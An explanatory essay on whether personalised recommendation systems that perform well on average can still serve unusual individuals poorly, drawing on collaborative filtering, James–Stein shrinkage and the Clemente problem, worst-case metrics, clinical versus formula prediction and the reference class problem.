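# Can personalised recommendations be good on average and still poor for particular people?

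## The question, and three ways a recommendation can be poor for someone

A personalised recommendation is a suggestion about what to watch, buy, read or do, tailored to the person who receives it. Shops, streaming services and news sites make such suggestions automatically, and AI assistants now make them in conversation. The people who run these systems judge them mostly by how well the recommendations turn out on average across all users.

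In their chapter *Uncomfortable Decisions*, the psychologist Paul Bloom and the philosopher L. A. Paul describe a case in which a good average doesn't help. Bloom dislikes cheese. If he went to the restaurant with the best reviews, he might find that it specialises in cheese, because most people like cheese, and he would have a terrible evening. The reviews could still be accurate, since the restaurant may be the best in town for nearly everyone who eats there.

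Can a system do well on average and still fail particular people in this way? If it can, the cause might be missing data, averaging itself, or values that people cannot put into words or have not yet formed.

### How a machine predicts what someone will like

*Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges* (Milano, Taddeo and Floridi) defines a recommender system roughly as a program that takes in information about a user's preferences and predicts how that user would rate things they have not yet tried. Content-based systems use the items themselves, offering a reader of crime novels more crime novels. Collaborative filtering uses information about other people instead. Most recommenders use patterns across users, such as "people who liked this also liked that", according to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022).

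An early version shows the mechanism plainly. Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994), in *GroupLens*, built a filter for Usenet, a network of online discussion groups with far more postings than anyone could read. Readers rated articles from 1 to 5, and the program assumed that people who had agreed in the past would probably agree again. The paper's example has four readers: Ken, Lee, Meg and Nan. To guess what Ken will think of a new article, the program first correlates his past ratings with those of each other reader. The result is a weight between −1 (their ratings move in opposite directions) and +1 (their ratings move together). Ken's weight is +1 with Meg, 0 with Nan and negative with Lee. The program then starts from Ken's average rating and adjusts it:

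predicted rating = Ken's average + Σ w(r − r̄) / Σ |w|

Here r is another reader's rating of the new article, r̄ is that reader's own average, and w is that reader's weight for Ken. Suppose everyone's average is 3, Meg's weight is 1 and Lee's is −0.8. Meg gave the article 5, so she contributes 1 × 2 = 2. Lee gave it 2 and contributes −0.8 × −1 = 0.8. Lee's low rating raises the prediction for Ken because Lee's weight is negative. Dividing the total, 2.8, by the sum of the weights' absolute values, 1.8, gives about 1.56. Adding Ken's average of 3 gives a prediction of 4.56. The prediction for Nan, who has partly agreed with Lee before, is lower, at 3.75.

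Nobody needs to know why Ken and Meg agree. A restaurant guide that worked this way could steer Bloom away from the cheese place even if the word "cheese" never appeared in its records, as long as he had rated enough restaurants and enough other diners shared his aversion. A plain star rating can't do this, because it gives everyone the same number. Personalisation means changing a recommendation according to data about the person who receives it.

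Resnick and colleagues acknowledged that their rule "will mislead on occasion", and they kept a separate table of ratings for each discussion group because two people may agree about technical articles but not about jokes. Four people who tried an earlier version found that the predictions came close to their interests only after a start-up period. When someone has few ratings, statisticians often prefer to use shrinkage, which moves the estimate for that person towards the group average to reduce overall error.

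AI assistants do something similar with a different kind of record. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, and can use someone's dietary preferences to refine a restaurant search. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once said they like Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. Google's Gemini also remembers information about its users, who can now view and edit it, as Campbell reported in *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* (2026).

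The assistant's evidence about other people comes mainly from text. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) describes a knowledge gap between language models, which absorb what people have written about the world, and recommender systems, which capture patterns in what users did. *RRCM* (2026) reports that even language models set up for recommendation often rely mostly on the one user's history and underuse signals from other users. *AMEM4Rec* (2026) finds the same underuse in agents with memory. So an assistant may have learned from Bloom that he hates cheese, but if he never said so, a collaborative filter is better placed to infer it from the behaviour of similar users.

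### Preference, value and well-being

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, whether they state it, show it in what they do or only feel it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) likewise treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, of the form "A prefers X to Y". Because a preference is only comparative, someone can prefer one dull film to another without thinking either is worth watching.

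A value is something a person cares about and would cite, or recognise, as a reason for ranking options as they do. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) uses a similar definition from the philosopher Charles Taylor, in which values are criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Its example is also about a restaurant. Someone who wants to reconnect with a dear friend looks for a place that is open and that allows the intimacy the conversation needs. Being open is only a practical requirement, while intimacy is a value because it concerns something the chooser wants to honour.

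Well-being is what is ultimately good for a person. Philosophers disagree about whether it consists of pleasure, getting what one wants, or a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship. On most accounts, a person can prefer something that is bad for them.

Of these three, preference is by far the easiest for a machine to measure, because choices can be recorded. If someone picks X from a set that also contained Y, economists count X as at least as good as Y for that person. A preference inferred this way is called a revealed preference, and a log of clicks and purchases contains many of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, economists came to treat well-being as the satisfaction of preferences, which choices could reveal, because pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to compare.

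Values are harder to infer from choices, since different values can produce the same choice. Suppose two people never order cheese, one because they can't stand the taste and the other because they object to dairy farming. Their order histories may be identical for years, and a system that only predicts orders can treat them alike without becoming less accurate. If a restaurant that serves only vegan cheese then opens, it would suit the person who objects to dairy farming very well and the person who dislikes the taste not at all.

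Well-being is no easier to infer from behaviour. People choose things for their own good, but also out of concern for others or commitment to a tradition or moral idea. A parent who buys a cartoon subscription, for example, may be buying it for a child and have no taste for cartoons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that one cannot tie preferences strongly to both choice and welfare.

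Researchers still often use what they can measure as a proxy for the others. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on fitting AI systems to human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that preferences miss the "thick semantic content" of values. In the vegan-cheese case, that content is the reason for the order, which anyone advising the two diners about the new restaurant would need to know.

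### Unlucky, uninformed, or aimed at the wrong thing

A recommendation can be poor for someone because of bad luck. Suppose a guide sends Bloom to a restaurant with no cheese on the menu. Nine in ten people with his record enjoy the restaurant, but he turns out to be the tenth, or the chef is off sick. The advice was sound, so although he had a bad evening, he has no real complaint against the guide and would be wise to use it again.

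A recommendation is uninformed if the system lacked a fact about the person that it could have had. The cheese restaurant is a clear example, because one question or a few past ratings would have prevented the mistake. Assistants with memory can also fail in this way. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT does not remember every detail from past chats, so a dislike that a user mentioned once may be missing when it is relevant to a recommendation.

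Whether a poor recommendation counts as bad luck or missing information depends partly on whose point of view one takes. *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation* (Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz, 2023) separates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance or from things no reasonable system would try to model. It treats most variation between users as aleatoric, on the assumption that users arrive at random. This makes sense for someone running the service, who doesn't know which user will log in next, but much less sense for Bloom, because the service could have learned the relevant fact about him by asking.

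Other recommendations succeed by the system's measure but fail by the person's own values, because they are aimed at the wrong thing. Milano and colleagues point out that someone has to define "good recommendation" before a program can use it, and that the definition varies with the business. In online retail, a good recommendation may be one that ends in a purchase, while news sites may use clicks as a proxy for relevance. Suppose a booking site sends the two friends who want to reconnect to a lively, popular restaurant of a kind they have both enjoyed before. They book and give the food five stars, but never manage to have the conversation they came for. The site records a success and recommends more places like it. More bookings and high ratings would not correct the error, because the site counts them as signs of a good recommendation.

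The same can happen with decisions that matter much more than dinner. Bloom and Paul imagine an AI concierge that chooses a job for someone by finding the jobs that relevantly similar people have liked most. They disagree about whether such a decision must also be authentic, but they agree that people want more than happiness. Bloom accepts that the concierge would be inadequate if it counted only happiness.

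### The argument in five steps

The worry behind all this can be set out as an argument.

1. Designers build recommendation systems, and judge them, by average performance.
2. A high average is compatible with bad results for some people.
3. Personalisation removes those bad results only where the data carry what matters to the person.
4. People cannot state some of what matters to them, and nobody can read it from their behaviour.
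5. So a system that is good on average will serve some people poorly.

Premise 1 is empirical, and it is well supported for recommender systems. In the standard evaluation that Ekstrand and colleagues describe, researchers score the system's output for each request against what the user turned out to want, then take the mean of the scores. The mean is useful for ranking systems, but it treats users as interchangeable. Klingefjord and colleagues describe a related method that is common in training AI assistants. Paid raters compare pairs of answers, and engineers fit a model to their judgements that gives every answer a single score.

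Premise 2 is arithmetic. If 99 diners rate their evening at 9 out of 10 and one rates it at 1, the mean is still 8.92. How often real averages include such a low rating, and who tends to give it, are separate empirical questions.

Premise 3 is partly a point of logic. Except by accident, a system cannot adjust to a difference between two people that doesn't show up in its data. How much the data do reflect is an empirical question, and sceptics should be careful here, because data can reflect what matters without describing it. In the GroupLens example, Ken may agree with Meg because of something neither of them could name, and the prediction still works.

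The remaining premise, premise 4, is the philosophical one, and most of the dispute is about it. "Cannot" might mean that this person, asked today, would not find the words, though a good interviewer or better questions might bring them out. It might also mean that no words or pattern of behaviour would ever be enough, perhaps because the person has not settled what they care about. The weaker reading is easy to believe and leaves plenty of room for better methods to help. The stronger reading needs a much better argument, because it would set a limit on any method.

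If step 5 means only that some people will get poor recommendations, it is true without premise 4, since any system that relies on probabilities will disappoint somebody. The argument matters only if step 5 means that some people would still get poor recommendations after the designers had collected every record they could. For that to follow, the hidden value must also change which option is best. A diner who loves quiet rooms but cannot express this loses nothing if the guide would have picked a quiet restaurant anyway.

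The people in step 5 may still have reason to use the system, since they have to choose somehow and their own guesses fail too. Bloom and Paul illustrate this with Perverse Man, an imaginary person whose tastes are the opposite of almost everyone else's. He would be miserable in a hotel rated 9.8 out of 10 and find one rated 1.4 perfect. They say no such man exists. People differ (a hotel may owe its rating to a golf course, which is no use to a guest who doesn't golf), but someone who knows only the ratings should still choose the hotel that others loved over the one they hated. Bloom's trouble at the restaurant would come from following the rating when he knew something that it left out, and he could avoid it by reading the menu.

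## How a good average can hide bad results

Suppose a town has 100 diners and two restaurants. Ninety of the diners would rate restaurant A at 9 out of 10. The other ten dislike cheese, which A puts in everything, and would rate it at 1. All 100 would rate restaurant B at 7. A guide that sends everyone to A gets an average rating of 8.2, compared with 7 for one that sends everyone to B, but ten diners get a meal they would rate at 1, and nobody gets one they would rate at 8.2. Ekstrand and colleagues make a similar criticism of averages in recommender research, writing that "there is no such thing as an 'average user'".

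Suppose the guide now uses past ratings to personalise its recommendations. It correctly identifies six of the ten cheese-haters and sends them to B. The average rises to 8.56, but the other four still have an evening worth 1. The guide will probably make the opposite mistake too. If it also moves three contented diners from A to B, the average is 8.50, still well above 8.2, so anyone judging by the average would keep the personalised guide. But those three people now get a 7 instead of a 9, and they would have done better with a plain list of the most popular restaurants. The four at 1 are no worse off than before. With perfect knowledge of everyone's tastes, the guide would average 8.8 and nobody would fall below 7.

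Better use of the same records might not help the four. If a diner has a probability p of hating cheese, A is worth 9 − 8p to them on average and B is worth 7, so B is the better choice only when p is above one in four. Suppose the four belong to a group of twenty diners whose records look alike, and the other sixteen are happy at A. Moving all twenty to B would gain 4 × 6 = 24 points and lose 16 × 2 = 32. A guide designed to maximise the average will therefore leave them all at A, even if it can predict that four of them will have a terrible time, because it can't identify which four.

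### Why a good system leans towards the average

The guide gives people the popular choice unless there is good evidence against it. Similarly, for quantities that vary by degree, shrinkage moves each person's estimate towards the group average, and moves it further when there is less evidence about that person.

Suppose people's taste for spicy food follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with average 0 and variance 1, so that about two thirds of people lie within 1 of the average. The guide has one observation per person, perhaps a single rating of a curry. This observation equals the person's true taste plus noise, because the diner may have been tired or the cook heavy-handed. The noise also has variance 1, so it is as large as the real differences between people.

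The obvious estimate of someone's taste is the observation itself. Its expected squared error is 1 for everybody. Alternatively, the guide can multiply every observation by some weight w between 0 and 1, which pulls it towards the average. For a person whose true taste lies at distance d from the average, and whose observation contains noise e, the estimate is w(d + e) and the error is we − (1 − w)d. Squaring this and averaging over the noise gives

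expected squared error = w² + (1 − w)²d²

The average of d² across the population is 1, so the average error is w² + (1 − w)². This is smallest, at 0.5, when w is one half. The guide therefore cuts its average error from 1 to 0.5 by halving everyone's observed distance from the average.

Halving works because an extreme observation is usually partly due to luck. Among people whose curry rating puts them at 2, the average true taste is only 1.

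The gain depends on how far a person is from the average. With w at one half, the expected error for a person at distance d is 0.25 + 0.25d². Someone exactly at the average has an error of 0.25, a quarter of what their own data would give. At a distance of 1.73 (the square root of 3), the error reaches 1, the same as from their own data. About 8 per cent of people are further out than that and would get a more accurate estimate from their own single observation. About one person in 370 is at a distance of 3 or more, where the error is at least 2.5.

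The guide can't exempt people with extreme tastes because it can't tell who they are. Someone whose true taste is 3 will typically produce an observation near 3, which the guide shrinks to about 1.5. But most people with an observation of 3 have milder tastes and some noise in the same direction, and for them as a group 1.5 is exactly right. Diners should therefore want the guide to shrink their estimates unless they know something special about their own palates. Someone who has known for twenty years that they love very hot food has good reason to ignore the result or, better, to tell the guide.

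### The James–Stein theorem

The guide could choose a weight of one half only because it knew how widely tastes vary. In the 1950s Charles Stein astonished other statisticians by showing that shrinkage can beat the raw observations without that knowledge. He and his student Willard James published a simple formula in 1961. The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives it as

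estimate for one person = (1 − (N − 2)/S) × that person's observation

where N is the number of people, S is the sum of everyone's squared observations, and the noise has variance 1. If the observations are widely scattered, S is large and the formula hardly moves them. If they are bunched together, it moves them a lot. When tastes really do have variance 1 and there are many people, the multiplier comes out near one half.

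For any group of three or more people whose observations carry independent, normally distributed noise, the James–Stein estimates have a lower expected total squared error than the raw observations, whatever the people's true tastes are. Shrinking towards the group's own average instead of a fixed point requires at least four people and a small adjustment to the formula. The people need not resemble one another. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, repeat an example in which a statistician estimates the batting skills of 18 baseball players together with the percentage of foreign cars in Chicago. Shrinking all 19 numbers towards their common average still lowers the expected total error, though the improvement is small when the true values are far apart.

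The theorem applies only to that total. Its proof shows that the expected total error equals N minus the expected value of (N − 2)²/S. The raw observations have an expected total error of N, and the subtracted term is always positive, so the expected total must fall. But S is a sum over the whole group, and the proof doesn't show how the reduction is divided among its members. The textbook chapter reports a simulation with ten cases, nine with true values between −0.81 and 1.89 and one at 4. Over a thousand runs, shrinkage cut the average total error from 10.12 to 8.13. The error fell for all nine ordinary cases but rose from 1.08 to 2.04 for the outlier.

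The best-known real test used baseball. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) took 18 players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season and predicted their batting averages (hits divided by attempts) for the rest of it. Shrinkage moved each player's early average toward the group's, which was 0.265. The early averages alone had 3.5 times the total squared error of the shrunken predictions, and shrinkage gave the better prediction for 15 of the 18 players. Frank Robinson had started at 0.378, shrinkage predicted about 0.29, and he hit 0.298.

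Roberto Clemente, at the top of the list, had started at 0.400. Shrinkage predicted 0.294 for him, and he went on to hit 0.346. In *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, Efron (2010) calls it the "Clemente problem" when a low total error hides poor results for unusual cases. Baseball fans knew from earlier seasons that Clemente was exceptional, but the formula treated him as one more member of a less talented group.

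Clemente is a slightly awkward example of the problem, however. His raw average of 0.400 was too high by 0.054, and the shrunken prediction was too low by 0.052, so ignoring the other players would not have helped. A better prediction required his record from previous years, which was easy to get, so his case is as much about missing data as about averaging. The outlier in the simulation is a clearer example, because that person's own data alone gave a better estimate on average.

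An error of 0.05 in a baseball player's estimated batting average harms nobody. In *Rejoinder* (2010), a reply to comments on his article, Efron points out that such a large correction towards the average, known as shrinkage, would be less welcome if the exceptional case were a drug. If shrinkage makes the most effective of many candidate drugs look mediocre, a company may drop it.

Vassend and colleagues argue that whether to shrink estimates depends partly on one's goal. They imagine Ms. Multi-Tasker, who has several quantities to estimate and wants the smallest total error, and Mr. One-at-a-Timer, who has the same quantities and evidence but cares about each estimate separately. Stein's result gives only Ms. Multi-Tasker a reason to shrink. The operator of a recommender is in her position, while each user cares about their own estimate.

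Still, the operator's interests and the users' are not generally opposed. Vassend and colleagues point out that when people's true values are close together, shrinkage can lower the expected error for every person. In the spicy-food example, it lowers the expected error for 92 per cent of people. The interests conflict over the other 8 per cent, who are hard to identify without information from outside the data.

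### Limiting how far any one person is moved

In the early 1970s Efron and Morris proposed a compromise, the "limited translation" estimator. It follows the shrinkage formula but limits how far it moves any person's estimate from their own data. Most people are close enough to the average that the limit doesn't affect them, but when someone's observation is extreme, the limit keeps their estimate close to it.

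In the spicy-food example, suppose the guide halves each observation but never moves it by more than 1. An observation of 1.6 still becomes 0.8, but an observation of 5 becomes 4 instead of 2.5. For a person at distance 3 from the average, the expected error drops from 2.5 to about 1.78. No one's expected error can exceed 2, however unusual their tastes, whereas without the limit it would grow indefinitely with distance. But the limit raises the average error across the population from 0.50 to about 0.53, and the error for a person exactly at the average from 0.25 to about 0.28.

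In the baseball data, limiting how far shrinkage can move a prediction from a player's own average also seems to protect individuals with little loss of overall accuracy. A limit of one standard deviation (0.066 in batting average) raises the prediction for Clemente from 0.294 to 0.334, and according to *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* it gives up only about 10 per cent of shrinkage's advantage over the raw averages. Efron and Morris calculated that a tighter limit of 0.68 standard deviations keeps 80 per cent of the expected improvement and reduces the largest expected error for any one player from 4.60 to 1.52, on a scale where the player's own data give 1.

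Even so, in the actual 1970 season the limit increased the largest individual error. That error was for Thurman Munson, who started at 0.178 and then hit 0.316. Full shrinkage predicted 0.244 for him, while the tighter limit kept the prediction closer to his misleading start, at 0.218. The rule protects people who are unusual, but it can't distinguish them from people who have merely had an unusual fortnight, so its predictions for the second group reflect more of their bad luck.

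Every rule of this kind involves a similar trade-off. *Estimation in moderately misspecified models* (2026) compares several rules and ranks the Efron–Morris estimator among the best, but notes that the user must choose a setting that balances good results near the centre against a small maximum error.

The trade-off is sometimes smaller than it looks, because abilities may not follow a bell curve, or normal distribution. Pericchi and Pérez (2011), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, trace the Clemente problem to measuring loss by squared error and assuming that abilities are normally distributed. Under that distribution very unusual people are extremely rare, so the formula moves every observation the same proportion of the way to the average. Assuming a wider spread of abilities would reduce the shrinkage for ordinary players as well as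 exceptional ones, which is undesirable. Pericchi and Pérez instead used distributions with heavier tails, which allow for more exceptional people. The resulting formulas still shrink ordinary observations considerably but leave extreme ones closer to their original values.

Using the Cauchy, a heavy-tailed distribution, raised the prediction for Clemente to 0.314 and cut the mean squared error across all 18 players by 5 per cent. Two more elaborate versions cut the error by 7 per cent. Protecting an unusual person can therefore also improve the average, if unusual people are more common than the system assumed. But 18 players are weak evidence of how common unusual people are. The Cauchy version also did slightly worse for Munson than ordinary shrinkage did.

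### What more data per person changes

The guide had to halve each observation because it had only one per person. If each diner rates n curries, the noise in their average rating has a variance of 1/n, and the best weight on their own data is n/(n + 1). The expected error for a person at distance d is then (d² + n)/(n + 1)². The following figures show this error for a few values of n.

| Ratings per person | Weight on own data | Average error with shrinkage | Error at distance 3 with shrinkage | Error from own data alone | Share of people whom shrinkage serves worse than own data |
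|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 8% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 13% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 15% |

With nine ratings, the diner at distance 3 has a smaller error than the average diner had with one. However, as ratings accumulate, the share of people for whom shrinkage does worse than their own data rises towards a ceiling of about 16 per cent. By then the two estimates are so close that few people would notice the difference, so a count of the people a system serves worse means little without the size of their loss.

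A larger population helps the guide estimate how widely tastes vary, and so how much to shrink each estimate, but this benefit soon runs out. When tastes have variance 1, the James–Stein formula with ten people has an average error 20 per cent higher than if the spread of tastes were known exactly. With a thousand people the gap is 0.2 per cent. Adding another million diners would then leave the average error at 0.5. To lower it, the guide would need more than one curry rating from at least some diners.

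People with long histories therefore get advice that is more closely tailored to them. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, describe the same pattern in many statistical models, which pull their estimates for a person more strongly towards what people have in common when that person's record is short or noisy. They expect related trouble with language models. Developers train these on text from many kinds of people, often to maximise average performance, and a model can score well overall while giving poor results for rare users or less represented languages. Personalising the model is difficult because each user's history is sparse and selective.

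*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) models a film recommender that scores each title by adding its popularity to an estimate of how well it suits the viewer. The system shrinks this estimate towards zero when it has little data, so it shrinks the estimates for little-watched titles more. When the evidence is very weak, the scores reflect only popularity, and the system recommends the same hit to everyone. It recommends a niche film instead only if the evidence that a viewer would like it is strong enough to outweigh the hit's greater popularity.

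Aridor and colleagues, who work at Netflix, compared this with an experiment on about 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the same version of the recommendation software throughout, while the other received every improvement Netflix released. The improvements moved recommendations away from the most-watched 5 per cent of titles, and viewing hours rose by 0.37 per cent. Nearly all the benefit went to moderately popular titles. The least-watched half of the catalogue hardly gained, which the researchers attribute to too little data on those titles and too few people who would like them best.

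The experiment groups titles by popularity, not viewers by taste, so it doesn't directly show how people with unusual tastes fared. Still, a subscriber whose favourites are all in the least-watched half may well have noticed no change. Researchers have measured this tendency to serve common tastes better, called mainstream bias, in several real recommenders.

### Measures that show what an average hides

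Anyone who worries about the four diners at A can report another figure alongside the average, such as the average result among the worst-served tenth of users. The example of the hundred diners shows what this figure adds and what it misses.

| What the guide does | Average | Average of the worst-served tenth | Diners at 1 | Diners worse off than with A for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 8.20 | 1.0 | 10 | 0 |
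| B for everyone | 7.00 | 7.0 | 0 | 90 |
| Moves six cheese-haters to B | 8.56 | 4.6 | 4 | 0 |
| Moves six cheese-haters and three contented diners to B | 8.50 | 4.6 | 4 | 3 |
| Perfect knowledge | 8.80 | 7.0 | 0 | 0 |

The worst tenth immediately shows the problem with sending everyone to A. But a guide designed only to improve this number would send everyone to B rather than use any imperfect personalisation, and 90 people would each lose 2 points. Both personalised guides also get the same score on this measure, because the three diners who lost out still have better evenings than the four who score 1. To find those three, one has to compare each person's result with what they would have had without personalisation. In practice nobody observes both evenings, so the comparison needs an experiment, which usually gives the difference for a group of similar people rather than for one diner.

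Designers can aim to improve results for the worst-served share of users, as well as measure them. In *Safe Collaborative Filtering*, Togashi, Oka and colleagues (2023) built a recommender that minimises "conditional value at risk", a finance term for the average loss in the worst part of a distribution, which here means the least satisfied users. On real datasets, the method performed very well for these users and remained computationally competitive with standard methods.

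Another approach measures how badly a ranked list could serve somebody, without identifying that person. *Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation* (2023) treats the worst-off user as the one who wants the lowest-ranked relevant item. Suppose a search for restaurants has five suitable results, four of them at the top and the fifth in 80th place. Most people will be happy with one of the first four. Someone who wants only the fifth has to scroll past 75 unsuitable ones, and the position of that last result measures how well the list serves them. This measure is deliberately pessimistic, since such a person may not exist.

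There is also always a worst tenth, even if every bad evening is just bad luck. Plotting the error against distance from the average can separate people for whom the system is repeatedly wrong from people who were unlucky once. In the spicy-food example, the error would climb from 0.25 at the centre to 2.5 at a distance of 3.

If the guide sorts people by the same observations it used to make its estimates, that plot will be flat, with an expected error of 0.5 at every distance, and will hide the problem. This is because the people who look extreme include both those who are truly unusual and those whose observations are merely noisy, and halving is right for the mixture. The guide needs a separate record for sorting people, ideally a long one. Efron and Morris had one because they could wait for the rest of the baseball season, about 370 more attempts for a typical player. A recommender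 can hold back part of each user's history for this purpose, but new users have no history to hold back, and their estimates are the ones the system shrinks most.

All these measures also depend on the rating reflecting how well the person was served. The two friends who gave the lively restaurant five stars but never had their conversation would be counted among the best-served diners.

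## What "best for this person" can mean

"Best for this person" can mean either the option that would turn out best or the best bet given the available information. A diner who hates cheese and follows the guide to restaurant A has a terrible evening and would have been happier at B. But A was still the right place to recommend if nothing in the guide's records suggested this dislike. A diner and a guide usually have different information, so their best bets for the same evening can differ.

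### The case for following the average

Suppose a visitor comes to the town with the hundred diners, and a local has to book them a table knowing only that visitors' tastes vary in the same way as residents'. At A, the visitor has a nine in ten chance of an evening they would rate 9 and a one in ten chance of one they would rate 1. Their expected rating is therefore 8.2 at A, compared with 7 at B. These figures are group averages, but they are also the right ones for this one visitor.

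The visitor may be unusual, but the average already includes unusual people in proportion to how common they are. Perverse Man, whose tastes are reversed, helps show how much evidence of being different a person would need before choosing against the average. Say the good hotel is worth 9.8 to ordinary guests and 1.4 to him, and the bad hotel is worth 1.4 to them and 9.8 to him. A traveller with a 1 in 100 chance of being Perverse Man can expect 9.72 at the good hotel and 1.48 at the bad one. The bad hotel becomes the better bet only when that chance exceeds one half. Bloom and Paul reason similarly about medicine, arguing that someone who believes, without evidence, that their own body is different should not refuse a vaccine that works for others.

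Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, argue that group statistics matter to decisions about one person, despite the common complaint that they have no bearing on a unique individual. They imagine a patient who asks how often an operation works and how often it kills. The doctor replies that the patient is unique and surely doesn't want to be a mere statistic, an answer no sensible patient would accept. They also imagine a prisoner whom a dictator forces to play Russian roulette once, with a choice of two revolvers. One has five live rounds and one empty chamber, and the other has one live round and five empty chambers. The choice of revolver clearly matters, even though the prisoner will never play again and there is no series of games to average over.

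### Formulas against experts

The patient might still do better with an expert who studied their case closely than with a formula. Researchers have tested this many times. In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude test score and a high-school record. The counsellors also had personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

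Grove and Meehl summarise 136 studies of this kind, on subjects including medical diagnosis, success in training, parole violations and business failure. They counted a difference as decisive if it was at least as large as the gap between being right 60 per cent of the time and 50 per cent. The formula was decisively more accurate in 64 studies, the expert was in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. The experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies, and never had less. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), gives the full analysis. It reports that the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of studies, depending on the method of analysis.

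These accuracy figures are averages, so some patients were presumably better off with the expert, but nobody could have picked them out in advance. Grove and Meehl looked for fields or types of expert where human judgement did better, but the eight exceptions had no obvious feature in common.

The studies don't support advice that ignores the individual, because the formulas used facts about each person. They mostly show that people are worse than equations at combining such facts. The experts were also predicting how other people would behave or recover. Someone who has known for decades that they can't stand cheese is in a different position from a counsellor who has met a student once, so we can't use a meta-analysis of counsellors and doctors to decide how far that person should trust a restaurant guide.

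### One person, many groups

People belong to many relevant groups, but the defence of the average assumed that the visitor belonged to only one. The logician John Venn wrote about this difficulty in 1866, and philosophers now call it the reference class problem. A reference class is the group of similar cases used to estimate the probability for one case.

Grove and Meehl use Meehl's own chance of dying within a year as their example. Actuaries had a great deal of data on white men aged 75. Adding his damaged heart valve raised his estimated chance of dying. Adding that he walked five miles a day, had quit smoking and was not overweight lowered it, and adding his thickened heart muscle raised it again. Each estimate was a correct frequency for some group that included him.

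The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest group with enough cases to give a stable frequency. But stability comes in degrees, and groups shrink quickly. Ten yes-or-no facts divide a population into 1,024 groups, and with enough facts each person is alone in theirs. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) considers whether the frequency might settle at a "deep" value as more facts about a person are added. Dawid finds little evidence that it would, and such evidence would be hard to collect because matching people run out first.

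Sometimes two groups overlap and neither is narrower than the other. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, repeat a puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only ten paid. Ten of the spectators are boy scouts, and nine of those paid. Three are Canadians, and two of those paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99 per cent if one goes by the whole crowd, 10 per cent if one goes by the scouts and 33 per cent if one goes by the Canadians. (Taken literally, the numbers give the answer away. Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one payer must be both, and that can only be Alfred. With a few more payers in the crowd the puzzle would stand.)

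The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem affects people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief as well as those who treat them as frequencies. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) reaches the same conclusion about medicine, because a doctor who treats a probability as a degree of belief still has to decide which facts about the patient should shape it.

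For someone who only has to choose, the problem is often harmless. In the town with two restaurants, A is the better bet for anyone whose chance of hating cheese is below one in four. If a diner's age group suggests 5 per cent, their neighbourhood 10 per cent and their past orders 20 per cent, they should go to A whichever figure is right. But if one group puts the diner above one in four and another puts them below, the average they are supposed to follow depends on which group is chosen, and the data don't determine that choice.

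### Two good models that disagree about one person

Statisticians can check whether predicted probabilities match frequencies, which is called calibration. If a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 30 per cent of them. But statisticians can't check the probability that one person will hate a meal on one occasion, because the person either hates it or doesn't.

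Calibration is a weaker test than it sounds. Dawid describes a place where it rains exactly every second day. One forecaster always gives a 50 per cent chance of rain. Another has a crystal ball, says 0 or 100 per cent and is always right. Both are calibrated over all days, but checking the odd-numbered days separately shows that the first forecaster is not calibrated on those days, because it rains on all of them or none.

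The same thing can happen with diners. Suppose 400 of them are in four equal groups, and two guides predict who hates cheese, one using only age and the other using only district.

| Diners | Share who really hate cheese | Prediction from age | Prediction from district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, suburbs | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Older, centre | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Younger, suburbs | 10% | 10% | 30% |
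| Younger, centre | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Both guides are calibrated. Each gives 200 people a 30 per cent chance of hating cheese, and 60 of them do. The guides are also equally accurate overall. But an older diner from the centre gets B from the age guide and A from the district guide, and the guides' overall records give that diner no reason to prefer one to the other.

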